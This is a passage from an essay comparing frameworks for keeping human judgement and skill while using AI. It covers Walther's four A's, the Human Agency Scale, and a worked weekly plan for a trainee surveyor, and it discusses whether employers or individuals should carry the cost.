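Shao and colleagues also suggest that workers will need interpersonal and organisational skills more, and information-processing skills less. They base this on comparing each skill's average pay with how much human involvement experts thought its tasks required. A comparison at one point in time cannot show a trend. People who supervise an AI's analysis also still need to know what a good analysis looks like. The survey did not test whether assigning tasks by the scale improves people's work or preserves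 their skills.

### Walther's four A's

In *Reclaiming Cognitive Autonomy in the Age of AI*, Walther focuses more on how AI affects workers and other users over time. She uses "agency decay" to mean the gradual erosion of human autonomy through overreliance on AI. People begin by experimenting with AI, then make it part of their routines, then rely on it and may eventually become addicted. A Thomson Reuters article that draws on her work defines agency decay as the erosion of people's willingness and perceived ability to make decisions. By that definition, someone could experience agency decay without losing any actual ability to make decisions.

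Walther's remedy has four parts:

- **Awareness** is noticing when one hands thinking over to a machine.
- **Appreciation** is valuing what people contribute, such as compassion and experience of living in a body.
- **Acceptance** is treating AI as a partner, without leaning on it as a crutch.
- **Accountability** is keeping a human being responsible for each decision.

She suggests that people spend five minutes a day reviewing which decisions they delegated, and do one task the next day without AI. She also wants schools to teach "double literacy", an understanding of both human decision-making and AI.

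These exercises are easy to try and probably harmless, but Walther reports no test of them and gives no data showing that people typically pass through her stages. The Sydney students did not hand over steadily more of their work during the ten weeks. They handed over the whole problem in 15% of their prompts in the first week and 19% in the last, but the share was lower in most of the weeks between. Their journals are only weak evidence against a steady progression, because students chose what to include.

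People's awareness of their own reliance on AI is also limited. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found a correlation of 0.355 between how much students thought they over-relied on AI and how much they actually did. Students therefore have some insight, but their impressions account for only about 13% of the variation in their over-reliance. In a daily review, people will notice tasks they remember delegating to AI, such as writing a letter, but they may miss assumptions they absorbed from what it wrote.

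### A trainee surveyor's week

Suppose a trainee surveyor inspects one house a week and writes a report for the buyer. An AI system can turn her notes and photographs into a complete report, which she could check in an hour. Her supervisor wants her to learn to write reports herself while still using the AI, and they agree on this plan.

| Day | What she does | What the AI does | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
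| Monday | Lists the main defects, her evidence and what the buyer needs to decide | Nothing | 30 min |
| Tuesday | Writes the section on the most serious defect | Nothing | 90 min |
| Wednesday | Checks the routine sections and answers objections to her diagnosis | Drafts those sections and raises the objections | 45 min |
| Thursday | Answers her supervisor's questions, including one she could not prepare for | Nothing | 15 min |
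| Friday | Records what she delegated and chooses something to try alone next week | Nothing | 15 min |

The plan borrows from several of the frameworks. On Monday she sets the aim, as Bandura and Yao would want. On Thursday she has to give reasons. For programmers, *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) similarly recommends tying each permitted kind of delegation to evidence that the learner still owns the decision. Friday's review resembles Walther's daily review.

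The frameworks disagree most about whether the trainee should spend 90 minutes on Tuesday writing a survey report without AI. If AI can write good reports with little human input, the task is H2 on Shao and colleagues' Human Agency Scale, which gives no reason for her to do it herself. The scale rates tasks rather than people, so a trainee's report and a veteran's would get the same level. Walther would keep the Tuesday session because it gives her regular work without AI. Yao would ask what the writing is for. If the trainee can explain on Thursday why she thinks the damp comes from a leaking gutter, and what would change her mind, she may already have the judgement that the report is supposed to show. If she has to learn to write clearly for anxious buyers, she needs the Tuesday session too.

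They would also disagree about what should happen after six months. Participants in the Marbach workshop suggested limiting AI's role at first and expanding it as people gain skill and confidence, so under their approach she might let AI draft more of the report. Walther might see the same change as a step from integration to reliance. The supervisor could not tell which view was right by counting her prompts. Shakiba and Chaffey would expect the prompts to change with the work, so a week spent looking up building regulations would not worry them.

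Tench would object that the plan never has the trainee ask who keeps the photographs of her clients' homes, or whether buyers should know that AI drafted part of the report. The plan also leaves her to work all this out with one supervisor, when the firm's trainees could agree on a rule together.

The firm could test whether Tuesday's writing is worth the time. It could let a randomly chosen half of its trainees skip the writing but still answer Thursday's questions. Six months later, all the trainees would report on an unfamiliar house without AI. If experienced surveyors who did not know who had skipped the writing found the two groups' reports equally good, the trainees could learn enough by explaining their judgements. A small firm would need to run the test with other firms to get a clear answer.

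### Who has to do the work

The plan takes three and a quarter hours a week, while checking an AI-written report takes one, a difference of nearly 60 hours over 26 weeks. If the firm allows her only one hour per report, she will have to practise in the evenings, while a trainee who accepts the AI's draft will go home on time and look just as productive.

Critics can therefore object that these frameworks make individuals responsible for a problem that employers, schools and AI companies created. Ferdman's structural argument implies that telling people to try harder will not work when their surroundings give them few chances to practise. Many teachers are in that position. EdWeek (2026) reports a survey of 2,069 American teachers in which 34% had received no guidance on AI and 48% only informal guidance. Some students told the Center for Digital Thriving that they felt pressure to use AI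 to keep up. Teaching these students to know their own values will not change how acting on those values affects their marks.

One reply is that most of the frameworks also make demands on institutions. Tench includes collective agency, and the 2025 draft credited Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who taught poor adults to read partly so they could challenge their conditions. Walther asks governments to fund the teaching of self-reflective critical thinking, and asks public bodies to document important decisions made with AI. Yao warns that institutions might use his argument to shift their duties onto individuals, and says people cannot meaningfully refuse AI if refusing brings delay, worse service or suspicion.

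Albert Bandura's theory supports another reply. According to *Social Cognitive Theory*, on his website, people's thoughts, behaviour and surroundings influence one another, so people partly shape the conditions they live under. Rules also change because somebody notices a problem and can explain it. A trainee who had never written a report would find it harder to argue that trainees need time to write them.

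These replies show that the frameworks do not ignore institutions, but they do not ensure that institutions will do their share. A five-minute review costs a firm almost nothing, while protecting two hours of a trainee's week costs money every month, so firms will be tempted to follow only the cheaper advice.

Yao proposes a "capacity impact statement" that would make this harder to hide. Before changing how people work, an institution would write down what is changing, who is responsible, which capacity the old practice developed or demonstrated, and who needs that capacity. It would also explain, with evidence, how people will still get to use the capacity, and say what would trigger a review. The surveying firm might state that trainees learn to diagnose defects by writing reports, that buyers depend on those diagnoses, and that each trainee will have two and a quarter paid hours a week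 to practise. It could promise to review the arrangement if two trainees in a row could not defend their findings. Nobody has tested whether such statements work, and a firm could fill one in and ignore it, though the trainee could at least point to the hours it had promised her.
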